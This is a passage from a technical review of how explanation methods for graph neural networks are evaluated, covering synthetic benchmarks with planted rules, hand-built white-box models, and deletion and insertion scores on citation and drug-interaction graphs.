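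Faber and colleagues designed three tests to avoid these problems. The infection test starts with a random graph in which a small share of the nodes are infected, 5% in the version described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022). Every other node's label is its distance to the nearest infected node, and the explanation is the path between the two. Nodes too far from any infected node for the GNN to detect one share a single label.

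The test uses only nodes with a single shortest path. If a node had two equally short paths, deleting an edge from only one of them would leave its distance unchanged, so the evidence would be redundant. With a single path, deleting an edge changes the distance if and only if the edge is on that path. The mask therefore contains exactly the edges that the correct answer depends on. This restriction leaves fewer nodes to test. In a version with 5,000 nodes and a two-layer network, *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) reports 1,057 nodes with a unique explanation.

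In the negative-evidence test, the model determines whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, which takes only one layer. If the answer is red, the edges to blue neighbours are evidence against it, so a good explainer should distinguish them from edges that have no effect. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* reuses the test and finds that GNNExplainer gives negative evidence an importance of zero.

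The experiment is named "saturation" in the paper's code, after another difficulty. Suppose a model subtracts the number of blue neighbours from the number of red ones and applies a sigmoid. With 15 red and 10 blue neighbours, the output is 0.993, and deleting one red neighbour lowers it only to 0.982. The gradient is small for every edge, although the edges together determine the answer.

The community test is closest in subject to the SBM experiment, but the code's documentation does not specify which random graph model generates the communities. By default, the test uses a four-layer network and repeats the experiment ten times.

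No explainer did well on all three tests. PGMExplainer, which approximates the GNN with a simpler probabilistic model, performed poorly. These failures are more informative than most because GNNs can solve at least two of the tasks. Müller and colleagues trained ordinary GINs that reached 98% accuracy on the infection test and 100% on the negative-evidence test. Their decision-tree model solved the negative-evidence test with one layer and about five decision nodes, so a simple rule is enough for that test.

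Comparing a model's accuracy with an oracle's can show how well the model was trained, even when the infection task is noisy. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) simulates an epidemic in which each infected person passes the disease to each neighbour only with a certain probability. The GNN predicted who would be infected with 82.51% accuracy, while an oracle reached 83.1%. Without that comparison, the GNN might look poorly trained. But accuracy close to the oracle's doesn't establish which contacts the model relied on, and when someone had several infected neighbours, the recorded chain of infection shows only the route the disease took.

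### A link predictor that needs no edges

The one-hot features in the 2023 experiment open a shortcut that none of these tests addresses. A one-hot feature selects one row of the first weight matrix, so every node has its own set of adjustable weights. Write $w_v$ for the row belonging to node $v$, and consider an encoder that averages the rows of a node and its neighbours:

$$z_i=\frac{w_i+\sum_{u\in N(i)}w_u}{1+|N(i)|}$$

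Training can set $w_v$ to (1, 0) for every node in the first block and (0, 1) for every node in the second. The training links supply the information for this, since a typical node in the SBM example has about ten edges inside its block and one outside. The model is tested on the same nodes it was trained on, so the weights already encode each node's block and the edges add no further information.

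Two unconnected nodes in the first block, each with ten neighbours inside the block and one outside, both have the vector (11/12, 1/12), and their inner product is 0.85. For one such node from each block, the inner product is 0.15. Deleting all the edges in the graph changes these values to 1 and 0. Same-block pairs still rank above all others, so the AUC stays at its ceiling. The mask then misrepresents the model as badly as it would if the node features revealed the blocks.

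Explainers can score very differently on this model, depending on what they measure:

| Edges deleted | Score for the same-block pair |
|---|---|
| None | 0.847 |
| One same-block edge at one endpoint | 0.841 |
| The cross-block edge at one endpoint | 0.917 |
| All edges | 1.000 |

An explainer whose score signs match the effects of deleting single edges would give every same-block edge at the endpoints a positive score and every cross-block edge a negative one. With a threshold of zero, it would agree perfectly with the mask on those edges. For GNNExplainer, the empty subgraph gives the highest score with no size penalty, as it can with cosine similarity, provided the encoder recomputes its averages as edges are removed. GNNExplainer would then mark no edges, so its sensitivity would be 0% and its specificity 100%.

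In the 2023 study, GNNExplainer marked almost nothing on the SBM graph. This could be because the model stored the blocks in its weights, or because the size penalty suppressed the marks even though the model inferred the blocks from edges. The published result does not distinguish between the two. Marking almost nothing would be close to the right answer in the first case but wrong in the second.

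A simple test is to delete all edges from the input of the trained encoder and recompute the AUC on the same test links. The model depends on the edges if the AUC falls to about 0.5, but if the AUC stays near the ceiling, the block assignments are stored in the weights.

But a model that doesn't need edges may still respond to them. A further test is to move one node's edges so that most of its neighbours are outside its stored block. Suppose a first-block node has ten neighbours in the second block and one in the first. The averaging model gives it the vector (2/12, 10/12), so it scores 0.78 with typical second-block nodes and 0.22 with typical first-block nodes. This model therefore follows the edges when they conflict with the stored block. A GIN can give a node's own features much more weight than its neighbours' features, and such a model would keep the node in its original block.

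Both tests take little compute because they need no retraining. They also apply to WS graphs, where the weights can store each node's position on the ring. Deleting every edge gives the model an input unlike anything it saw in training, so a fall in AUC could come partly from the unfamiliar input. If the AUC stays high, however, that is hard to explain unless the weights store the answer.

### A good score without any training

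A model may also agree with the mask before it has learned anything. The one-layer encoder that adds up one-hot features counts common neighbours exactly. Now multiply its vectors $h_i$ by a matrix $W$ of random weights with $d$ columns, as in a network that nobody has trained yet. If the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h_iW)\cdot(h_jW)\big]=h_i\cdot h_j$$

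On average, the untrained network scores an unlinked pair by its number of common neighbours. Dong and colleagues used this property of random vectors to estimate common neighbours.

With 64 columns and normally distributed weights, the noise is small enough that the mask's effect is visible. An example is the link from 0 to 2 in the ring with $K=2$, scored with that link left out of the input. Deleting either of the other two edges of the triangle lowers the score by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. Deleting one of the other four edges at the endpoints changes it by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Deleting any other edge has no effect. An explainer that measured these changes correctly would almost always rank the two triangle edges first. With a threshold of zero, it would also mark about two of the four irrelevant edges at the endpoints, for a specificity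 of about 86% within the two-layer computation graph.

The explainer is correct here, since the random network does respond to common neighbours, but its high score doesn't show that a model learned the rule in training. More layers and ReLUs would change the numbers, so the practical approach is to run the explainer on an untrained copy of the network being studied and report that score beside the trained network's score.

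### Random graphs with an expected answer

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) tested GNNExplainer against an expectation about features. They trained networks to distinguish Barabási–Albert (BA) graphs from Erdős–Rényi (ER) graphs, which place a fixed number of edges at random. Each node had four features: its degree (number of neighbours), its clustering coefficient, the average degree of its neighbours, and its core number. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ neighbours.

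ER and BA graphs differ mainly in their degree distribution. ER degrees cluster around the average, while BA graphs have a few nodes with very many neighbours. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov therefore expected degree to be the most important feature. They trained GCNs, GINs and graph attention networks (which learn how much weight to give each neighbour), each with one to four layers. Every model classified the graphs perfectly, but GNNExplainer often gave average neighbour degree and core number as much importance as degree, or more. Its scores also changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. Only the low importance of clustering was both stable and expected.

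The expectation itself is doubtful. To classify a graph, the networks averaged the vectors of all its nodes, and both kinds of graph had 300 nodes and about three edges per node. These are approximate averages for the three features in question:

| Feature | ER graphs | BA graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 6 | 6 |
| Average neighbour degree | 7 | 12 |
| Core number | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The average degree is the only value in the table that does not distinguish the graphs. The neighbour-degree values follow from the formula $\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$ for graphs without degree correlations, where $k$ is a node's degree and the brackets denote averages. A few very large hubs raise $\langle k^2\rangle$ in the BA graphs.

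The core numbers follow from how the graphs are built. Each new node in a BA graph is added with three edges, so the newest node in any group has at most three neighbours in that group. No node can therefore have a core number above 3, and practically all have exactly 3. According to the theory of large random graphs, about 79% of nodes in an ER graph with an average degree of 6 belong to a subgraph where every node has at least four neighbours, so they have a core number of at least 4. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov list core number among the properties that should not matter, but its average alone is enough to separate nearly all of these graphs.

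The networks can still use degree. A layer with a ReLU can respond only to nodes above a certain degree, and message passing can turn the degrees of neighbours into something like average neighbour degree. So the networks had at least three clues, any of which could have been enough. Networks that start from different random weights may rely on different ones, so there is no reason to expect GNNExplainer to rank degree first for all of them.

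This weakens the case against GNNExplainer, but it could still be at fault. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov suggest that results may vary between seeds because the networks learned to use different features or because GNNExplainer found different solutions. Rerunning GNNExplainer with new seeds on one fixed network would isolate the variation that comes from GNNExplainer itself. Replacing one feature at a time with the same constant for every node would then show which features that network needs. If accuracy collapsed when core number was replaced, but GNNExplainer had ranked core number low, GNNExplainer would be at fault.

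They also ran the experiment on rewired versions of four real networks, which ranged from 500 to 20,906 nodes: US airports, the internet, human protein interactions and a web of trust between users of the encryption program PGP. For each network, they generated 100 random graphs at each of three levels of preserved structure. The 0k graphs keep only the original numbers of nodes and edges. The 1k graphs also keep every node's degree, and the 2k graphs also keep the number of edges between nodes of each pair of degrees. The trained models had to identify each graph's level and again did so perfectly.

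The expected answer is better founded here, at least in part. The 1k and 2k graphs have exactly the same degrees, so the degree feature cannot separate them until message passing combines it with the edges, and average neighbour degree is the natural feature for telling them apart. In GINs with more than one layer, degree generally became less important for the 1k and 2k airport graphs. But the scores again varied with seed and vector size, and under some settings clustering, usually the least important feature, ranked above degree or average neighbour degree.

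Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov were most surprised that the importance scores looked similar across such different networks. This may simply be because the three levels differ in the same way for every network, so the same features can solve the task each time. Whatever the cause, their broader conclusion is right that a feature ranking from one trained network is not a reliable guide to what distinguishes the graphs in general.

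### The case for planted rules

Despite their criticisms, Faber and colleagues recommend synthetic data with known answers. A common alternative on real graphs is to delete the part of the graph that the explanation highlights and see whether the prediction changes. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* repeats their objection to this test. If either of two motifs is enough for a label and a graph contains both, deleting one doesn't change the prediction, so that motif looks unimportant even though the model used it. Deletion also produces graphs unlike those in the training data. With a planted rule, a researcher can at least control how many motifs each graph contains and exclude graphs with redundant ones.

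Agreement with a planted rule is also hard to dismiss, because Integrated Gradients is not given the rule that generated the graph. If it recovers the mask much better on the trained network than on an untrained copy, and much better than a baseline that marks the nearest edges, the simplest explanation is that the network learned something close to the rule in training and Integrated Gradients detected it. Disagreement could come from either the model or the explainer, so this kind of benchmark is better at confirming that an explainer works than at showing that it fails.

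*GInX-Eval* (2023) evaluates the planted mask in the same way as the explainers' outputs, alongside random scores and an inverted mask that replaces each edge score $w$ with $1-w$. If the planted mask describes a model's behaviour no better than random scores do, explainers should not be penalised for disagreeing with it. For a Watts–Strogatz link, a researcher could delete the two or four triangle edges and compare the change in the prediction with the change from deleting the same number of other edges at the link's endpoints.

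The SBM experiment needs the edge-free test first, because one-hot identities make the shortcut easy to learn. Giving the nodes new random vectors at every training step would remove the shortcut, since no weight could then be tied to a particular node. But the network would have to find the blocks from the edges, which is harder, so the result might be a weak model with an AUC well below the ceiling.

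## Controlled generators and hand-built models that make the ground truth certain

Agarwal and colleagues tried to make trained models follow the planted rule by controlling the data. Their generator, ShapeGGen, is meant to leave a network fewer ways to predict the label correctly. Other researchers set the model's weights by hand, so they know its rule before running any explainer.

### Counting motifs with ShapeGGen

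In BA-Shapes, part of a house is often enough to identify a node's label, whereas ShapeGGen makes the label depend on how many motifs are next to the node. ShapeGGen starts with many copies of a motif, such as the five-node house, and attaches a random number of new nodes to each copy, favouring motif nodes that already have many edges. It then connects the resulting subgraphs into one large graph. The standard dataset, SG-Base, uses 1,200 houses and has over 10,000 nodes.

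Agarwal and colleagues define the label of node $v$ as

$$y_v=\Big(\text{number of motifs with at least one node in } N(v)\Big)-1$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. Each node starts out next to one motif, so its label is 0. An edge between two subgraphs can bring a second motif into the neighbourhood and change the label to 1. ShapeGGen removes any connecting edge that would give a node more motifs than there are classes.

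The generator also produces three masks for each node. The node mask marks every motif node within the network's reach. The edge mask marks edges that join two such nodes, or one such node and the node being explained. The feature mask marks the features that correlate with the label.

Agarwal and colleagues say this design avoids redundant explanations, trivial explanations and weak predictors. It makes trivial explanations less likely to succeed, because every node is next to a motif and finding a house nearby does not reveal the label. But some redundancy remains, because a node inside a house has two or three neighbours in the same house, and any one of them is enough for the house to count. A network could also predict 0 by default and respond only to signs of a second motif, much as the model of Müller and colleagues predicted a cycle whenever it found no house.

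The mask for a three-layer network also includes motifs up to three steps away, although the label depends only on motifs one step away. A model can also use node features instead of the motifs, since four of the 11 features in SG-Base correlate with the label.

ShapeGGen gives each node one mask that combines all the motifs within reach. Molecules in the datasets released with it can have several valid explanations, and the best-match Jaccard score applies to these. In a molecule with two separate benzene rings, each ring counts as an explanation of the label "contains benzene". An explainer that marks the six atoms of one ring scores 1, and one that marks both rings scores 6/12, or 0.5. If the network responds to both rings, the more complete explanation gets the lower score.

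### What the generator cannot control

Agarwal and colleagues still had to train the networks they explained. They scored edge explanations on SG-Base by their agreement with the planted mask and by their unfaithfulness, which measures how much the prediction changes when the network receives only the edges the explainer selected. Unfaithfulness is 0 if the prediction stays the same and approaches 1 as the change grows.

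| Explainer | Agreement with the mask (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.135 | 0.419 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| PGExplainer | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| SubgraphX | 0.271 | 0.548 |

SubgraphX, which searches for an important group of nodes and returns the edges among them, agreed best with the mask, but its edges preserved the prediction less well than random ones did. PGExplainer agreed with the mask less than random edges did, yet preserved the prediction best. If the network relied on the planted motifs, one would expect edges that agreed better with the mask to preserve the prediction better. The network may have learned something else, or it may behave erratically when most of a node's surroundings are missing. SubgraphX also has an advantage in the first column, because the mask, like its output, consists of the edges among a group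 of nodes.

The generator is more useful for studying how explainers respond to different kinds of graph, though its ready-made datasets sometimes differ in more than one property. Agarwal and colleagues found that unfaithfulness was 60% lower on a dataset with triangles than on one with houses, and concluded that explainers struggle with large explanations. But the triangle dataset also had slightly larger subgraphs and less distinct node features.

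Tortorella (2025) argues that generated datasets are too easy and make explainers look better than they are, while realistic datasets are so scarce that comparisons depend heavily on chance. Tortorella proposes deriving explanations automatically from existing graph classification datasets using Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, which repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. This brings the test closer to real graphs, but the explanations are still only true to the data.

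### White boxes for features

*A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (Monti, Perotti, Panisson and two others, 2024) replaces the trained network with three types of white-box classifier with readable rules. The benchmark is based on the idea that an explainer should be able to tell whether a model relies on a given feature to classify a node. It includes a proof that the features able to change the classification are exactly the ones the designers intended to be important.

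Suppose a classifier flags a bank customer if most of the customer's contacts have defaulted on a loan. The contacts' default records are then important and their ages are not, even if age and default are correlated in the data. An explainer that gives age a high score is therefore wrong.

The experiments, on synthetic and real data, found that explainers often reacted counter-intuitively to technical details that a user could easily overlook. However, a feature-level test cannot check the edge masks used for SBM and WS graphs. It can show that default records matter, but not which contacts' records decided a particular case.

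### A GNN that imitates label propagation

The 2025 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues extends the approach to edges. Its model imitates label propagation, a method for spreading known labels through a graph by giving each unlabelled node the majority label of its neighbours. With two classes, a node known to belong to the first class has the vector $X_v=(1,0)$, a node known to belong to the second has $(0,1)$, and an unlabelled node has $(0,0)$. One layer computes

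$$H_v^{(1)}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)}X_uW\Big),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the output is

$$M(v)=\sigma\big(H_v^{(1)}w^\top\big),\qquad w=(1,-1)$$

The sum counts the neighbours in each class. Multiplying by $W$ gives each class's count minus the other's, and the ReLU sets the negative difference to zero. The probability that the node belongs to the first class is therefore the sigmoid of the first class's count minus the second's.

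For a node with three neighbours in the first class and one in the second, the sum is (3, 1). Multiplication by $W$ gives (2, −2), and the ReLU leaves (2, 0). The probability of the first class is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88.

| Edges removed | Lead of the first class | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 |
| One to a first-class neighbour | 1 | 0.73 |
| Two to first-class neighbours | 0 | 0.50 |
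| The one to the second-class neighbour | 3 | 0.95 |

No single edge deletion changes the predicted class, so checking the class after deleting each edge on its own would reveal no important edges. Nerini and colleagues avoid this by looking for sets of edges.

### Minimal important subgraphs

Let $E$ be the set of edges, $c$ the predicted class and $p_c$ its probability. A set of edges $A$ is an important subgraph if removing it overturns the prediction and removing any smaller part of it does not:

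$$p_c(E\setminus A)\le 0.5\quad\text{and}\quad p_c(E\setminus B)>0.5\ \text{ for every } B\subsetneq A$$

A tie counts as overturning the prediction. In the example, any two of the three edges to first-class neighbours form an important subgraph, so there are three such subgraphs. The edge to the second-class neighbour belongs to none of them, since removing it strengthens the prediction. An edge is important if it belongs to at least one important subgraph, so the three edges to first-class neighbours are important and the fourth edge is not.

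A single first-class edge gives a probability of 0.73, which is sufficient, so the other two look dispensable under GNNExplainer's objective. The definition of Nerini and colleagues instead counts all three, because each can help to overturn the prediction. The planted SBM mask also counts redundant edges.

In this small example, Integrated Gradients violates the benchmark's axiom that every important edge must have a larger absolute score than every unimportant one. If it starts with all edge weights at zero, each first-class edge scores +0.19 and the second-class edge scores −0.19, so their absolute values are equal, although the signed scores separate them perfectly. Nerini and colleagues plot false positive rates over both negative and positive thresholds in their experiments, so they seem to have ranked edges by signed scores, which is a more lenient test for such methods than the axiom.

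Nerini and colleagues apply the definition only to node labels and leave link prediction to future work, but it also fits the common-neighbour model from the WS section. Suppose that model predicts a link whenever two nodes have at least one common neighbour. Nodes 0 and 1 in the ring have two, −1 and 2, so overturning the prediction requires cutting one edge on the route through each. There are four such pairs of edges, and each pair is an important subgraph. Together, they contain exactly the four edges of the triangle mask.

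### Adding a second layer

To imitate further rounds of label propagation, Nerini and colleagues repeat the layer but first scale each neighbour's vector to length 1:

$$H_v^{(l)}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)}\frac{H_u^{(l-1)}}{\lVert H_u^{(l-1)}\rVert}W\Big),\qquad l=2,\dots,L$$

Because of the scaling, a neighbour with a lead of ten counts no more than a neighbour with a lead of one. A neighbour whose own neighbours are tied has a zero vector and counts for neither class.

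For a two-layer model whose prediction $c$ for node $r$ is not a tie, they prove that two kinds of edge are important:

- edges from a neighbour $s$ to $r$, if $s$ has class $c$ after the first layer;
- edges from a node $t$ to such a neighbour $s$, if $t$ has the initial label $c$.

The important edges thus form continuous paths, which start at nodes with the predicted label and reach $r$ through neighbours that agree with it.

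Edges outside the proposition's two groups can also be important when there are ties. Suppose $r$ has two neighbours. One has class $c$ after the first layer. The other, $s$, is tied because it receives one message from a node $t$ with label $c$ and one from a node with the other label. The lead of $c$ at $r$ is 1. Deleting only the edge from $t$ to $s$ gives $s$ the other class and reduces the lead to 0, which overturns the prediction. The edge therefore meets the definition, but it is in neither group because $s$ does not have class $c$. A benchmark that takes its mask from the proposition alone labels this edge incorrectly.

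### Random graphs and citation networks

The synthetic experiments used 1,000-node Erdős–Rényi graphs in which every pair of nodes had the same probability of an edge. That probability was 0.005, 0.01 or 0.05, which gives about 5, 10 or 50 neighbours per node. Nerini and colleagues gave random labels to 80% of the nodes and rewired a third of the edges starting at labelled nodes to lead to nodes with the same label. For each graph, they explained the two-layer model's predictions for 100 initially unlabelled nodes.

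They tried SubgraphX and the four explainers from the 2023 study. SubgraphX took much longer and did worse, so they left it out of the plots. It had ranked highest on ShapeGGen, but it selects nodes first and returns every edge among them, including edges that are unimportant under the white-box definition. They ran GNNExplainer for 10,000 training steps per explanation because its results improved with more steps.

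The paper plots the ROC AUC and precision-recall AUC for the random graphs but doesn't give their averages. No explainer always ranked the important edges first, and several did worse as the graphs became denser. The precision-recall AUC again showed the explainers' mistakes more clearly than the ROC AUC, especially on dense graphs.

The other experiments used three citation networks (Cora, PubMed and OGBN-ArXiv), with the true labels given for 80% of the papers. These networks have more than two classes, so $W$ has 1 on its diagonal and −1 everywhere else. The model then predicts a class for a paper only if more of the paper's labelled neighbours belong to that class than to all the others combined. If a paper has three labelled neighbours in one class and two in each of two others, the model makes no prediction.

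The table gives the mean precision-recall AUC in percent over 100 nodes, before and after the path correction described below.

| Explainer | Cora | PubMed | OGBN-ArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 99.1 → 99.5 | 99.1 → 99.1 | 95.3 → 95.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 99.5 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 92.1 → 96.9 |
| Deconvolution | 91.3 → 99.7 | 95.3 → 98.7 | 65.7 → 96.2 |
| LRP | 99.4 → 100.0 | 98.9 → 100.0 | 97.5 → 99.2 |

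Scores on Cora and PubMed are high partly because the task is easy. Papers mostly cite papers in the same field, so a large share of the edges are important and even a random ranking would score well. The table has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how well a random ranking would do.

On OGBN-ArXiv, which is larger and denser, Deconvolution was clearly the weakest method before correction and LRP had the highest average. The 2023 study had found Deconvolution better than LRP, but it used a different task and different models.

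### Two recurring errors

Many false positives were edges from a second-order neighbour to a direct neighbour whose own edge to the target was unimportant. Nerini and colleagues correct this by lowering the scores of edges leading into a direct neighbour $s$ if the edge from $s$ to the target scores below a threshold. The threshold is 0 for the signed methods and 0.5 for GNNExplainer.

The correction raised Deconvolution's average on OGBN-ArXiv by 30.5 points. It helped GNNExplainer little because that method tended to mark the whole misleading path as important, so no low score near the target triggered the rule.

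Some of this gain comes from how the mask was defined, since the correction builds the mask's path structure into the explanation. The rule is also wrong in the tie example, where the edge from $s$ to $r$ is unimportant but the edge from $t$ to $s$ can overturn the prediction. A trained network without the scaling step could break the rule more often, because an edge that weakens a neighbour's evidence against the predicted class may raise the target's score even if the neighbour still counts against that class.

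The other error was numerical. In dense graphs, LRP and Deconvolution produced many scores so close to zero that Nerini and colleagues suspected underflow, which occurs when a number is too small for the computer to represent. The sigmoid probably contributes. With 35 neighbours for one class and 15 for the other, the lead is 20 and the sigmoid's slope is about $2\times10^{-9}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\sigma(20)$ rounds to 1, so software that calculates the slope as $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ returns zero. Integrated Gradients is less vulnerable because its path also passes through points where the lead is small.

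Nerini and colleagues corrected this by scaling the weights by a factor of at most 1, which leaves every predicted class unchanged. A factor of 0.25 reduces the lead of 20 to 5, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.007. After both corrections, Deconvolution performed about as well as Integrated Gradients, and LRP improved similarly. In a trained network with constant terms, shrinking the weights could change the predictions. Explaining the score before the sigmoid would avoid the flat part without altering the network.

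### The same rule with different weights

A white-box model settles whether an explanation is right for that model. Whether the result carries over to trained networks is uncertain, because many sets of weights can implement the same rule. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, provide the best evidence on how much this matters. They set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand, each to detect a different chemical motif in real molecules. Every message is a product of three terms:

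$$m_{ij}=\text{ReLU}(x_i^\top W_{\text{from}})\odot\text{ReLU}(x_j^\top W_{\text{to}})\odot\text{ReLU}(e_{ij}^\top W_e)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe the two atoms, $e_{ij}$ describes the bond between them, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A message gets through only if both atoms and the bond are of the right kind. The largest network built this way has seven layers. The motifs contain no rings, because standard message passing cannot detect rings in general.

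The networks made no errors on millions of molecules from the PubChem database, including many chosen for resembling the motif without containing it. Setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing the atom, so zeroed features are a natural baseline for Integrated Gradients.

Matuszek and colleagues gave each network two alternative final steps. One takes the maximum over all atoms, and the other uses products to check whether any atom has completed the motif. Both versions classified every molecule correctly. With the product version, Integrated Gradients ranked all motif atoms above all other atoms in every molecule tested for 11 of the 14 motifs, but with the maximum version it did so for only one. If a molecule contains the motif twice, the maximum can pass the gradient to just one copy, while the ground truth marks both.

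They also built a second network for one of the motifs by adding redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. The predictions for real molecules stayed the same, but Integrated Gradients now spread its scores over atoms outside the motif. Integrated Gradients depends only on the network's outputs along the walk from the baseline, so the two networks must differ at the intermediate points, where the atoms' features are only partly present. No real molecule corresponds to such a point, so accuracy on real molecules cannot reveal the difference.

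GNNExplainer came close to a perfect score on the citation networks but did no better than chance on most of the motifs. For the motifs, it used default settings and had to rank atoms instead of edges. The difference between the models probably matters too. The product version always outputs exactly 0 or 1 for a real molecule, and a small change to the input often has no effect on the output. Plain gradients failed for this reason. GNNExplainer also follows gradients, so it may get little guidance from such a model, whereas a trained classifier's output usually changes more gradually.

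Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark as a leaderboard and leave open how often trained networks cause the same failures. This caution also applies to the 2025 results, which show that Deconvolution can rank edges badly even when the model's rule is known with certainty. A trained network might cause that error more often, less often or not at all.

### Measuring importance in a trained network

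Researchers can also keep the trained network and derive the ground truth by changing its input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) does this for images, tables and time series, measuring a component's importance by how much removing it changes the output. The paper does not cover graphs, where removing one edge at a time can miss redundant evidence.

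Minimal important subgraphs would solve that problem, and their definition does not require hand-set weights, but there may be too many edge sets to check. For the WS link from 0 to 1, the two-layer computation graph has 14 edges, so a trained network could be run on all 16,384 possible sets. The resulting mask would be accurate for that network, although some of the reduced graphs would be unlike its training data. The SBM example has about 190 edges and roughly $10^{57}$ possible sets, which makes an exhaustive search impossible.

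## Scoring explanations on real graphs without a ground truth

A real graph has no planted rule or hand-set weights to check an explanation against, and it usually has too many sets of edges to try them all. Researchers commonly use a deletion test instead, in which they rank the edges by importance score, remove them in that order and measure how the model's output changes. Borile and colleagues adapted such a test to link prediction from one that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed for image models in 2018.

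### The area score

Borile and colleagues draw a deletion curve by removing edges in order of score, highest first, and recording the predicted probability of the link at each step. They draw an insertion curve by starting with no edges and adding them in the same order. They draw the same two curves for node features. If the explainer ranks the edges well, the deletion curve should fall early and the insertion curve should rise early.

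How early depends on the graph, so they compare each curve with the average curve for many random orders. Let $A_+$ be the area between the two curves where the explainer's curve is higher, and $A_-$ the area where it is lower. Let $U$ be the whole area above the random curve, and $L$ the whole area below it. The scores are

$$s_{\text{ins}}=\frac{A_+}{U}-\frac{A_-}{L}\qquad s_{\text{del}}=\frac{A_-}{L}-\frac{A_+}{U}$$

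A score of 1 means a few edges carry nearly all the evidence and the explainer ranked them first. A score of 0 means the explainer's order is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse.

Even a perfect ranking can fall far short of 1. Suppose the computation graph has ten edges, and the output is 1 as long as at least one important edge is present and 0 otherwise. These are the scores of an explainer that ranks every important edge first:

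| Important edges out of ten | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

When eight edges are interchangeable, a random order adds one of them almost at once and usually removes the last one near the end. A low area score can therefore come from a poor explainer or from a prediction with many redundant reasons.

The decoder can lower deletion scores further. If deletion drives the inner product of the two node vectors to zero, the sigmoid returns 0.5 rather than 0. If the deletion curve never drops below 0.5, the deletion score cannot exceed 0.5, however good the ranking. Insertion scores don't have this limit. Borile and colleagues warn against comparing insertion scores with deletion scores because they are normalized differently.

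### Citations and drug interactions

The test was applied to two citation networks, Cora and PubMed, and to a network of 1,514 approved drugs with 48,514 known interactions. The table gives the median edge scores for a GIN with an inner-product decoder.

| Explainer | Cora, insertion | PubMed, insertion | Drugs, insertion | Cora, deletion | PubMed, deletion | Drugs, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
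| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Deconvolution | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| LRP | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.23 |

Integrated Gradients came first or tied for first in every column. Its lead over Deconvolution is small given how much scores varied from link to link, with standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.29 for Integrated Gradients' insertion scores. LRP was no better than a random order on either citation network.

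GNNExplainer did poorly on the citation networks but nearly matched Integrated Gradients on drug insertion. A drug in this network has about 64 interactions on average, while a paper in Cora has about four links. Borile and colleagues see the most practical value here, because a high score means a pharmacologist can ignore most of the neighbouring interactions. The deletion scores are a reason for some caution, because a few interactions may be enough to produce the prediction while many others would have worked as well.

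For node features, Integrated Gradients again had the highest insertion scores (0.96, 0.92 and 0.88). GNNExplainer did much better on features than on edges in the citation networks, with feature scores of 0.86 on Cora and 0.68 on PubMed. The drug features are vectors that Node2Vec computed from the interaction network, so deleting an interaction's edge from the model's input does not remove any influence it had on those vectors.

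The insertion test also suits Integrated Gradients, because the method gradually raises edge weights from zero to their values in the full graph, which closely resembles inserting edges. Its high scores are good evidence that it predicts the effect of adding edges, but weaker evidence that it would outperform other methods under another definition of importance.

### Why edges mattered to GIN and hardly to VGAE

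On Cora, the VGAE predicted links slightly better than the GIN (AUC 0.95 against 0.90), but every explainer's edge rankings for the VGAE were hardly better than a random order. Borile and colleagues suggest that the VGAE relies mostly on node features, while the GIN also uses the network structure.

A possible reason is how each encoder combines messages. Papers tend to cite papers on the same subject, so suppose, as an extreme case, that a paper and its four neighbours all have the same feature vector $x$. A GIN layer with plain sums gives the paper the vector $5x$. Deleting one edge reduces this to $4x$ and lowers the inner product with any other node by 20%. An encoder that averages the vectors gives $x$ both before and after the deletion.

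In that case, a score near zero reflects the model rather than the explainer. Suppose that inserting every edge raises the predicted probability only from 0.70 to 0.80, that no edge lowers it, and that the random curve averages 0.75. Even the best possible ranking then gains only about 0.05 of the 0.25 area above the random curve, so it scores 0.2.

Comparing the two encoders is less reliable than comparing explainers on one encoder. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* warns against using scores based on raw outputs to compare models, because the models' decision boundaries and output scales differ. The edge-free test proposed for the SBM models would be more direct, since an AUC that stayed near 0.95 would mean that the features alone are enough.

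### Graphs the model has never seen

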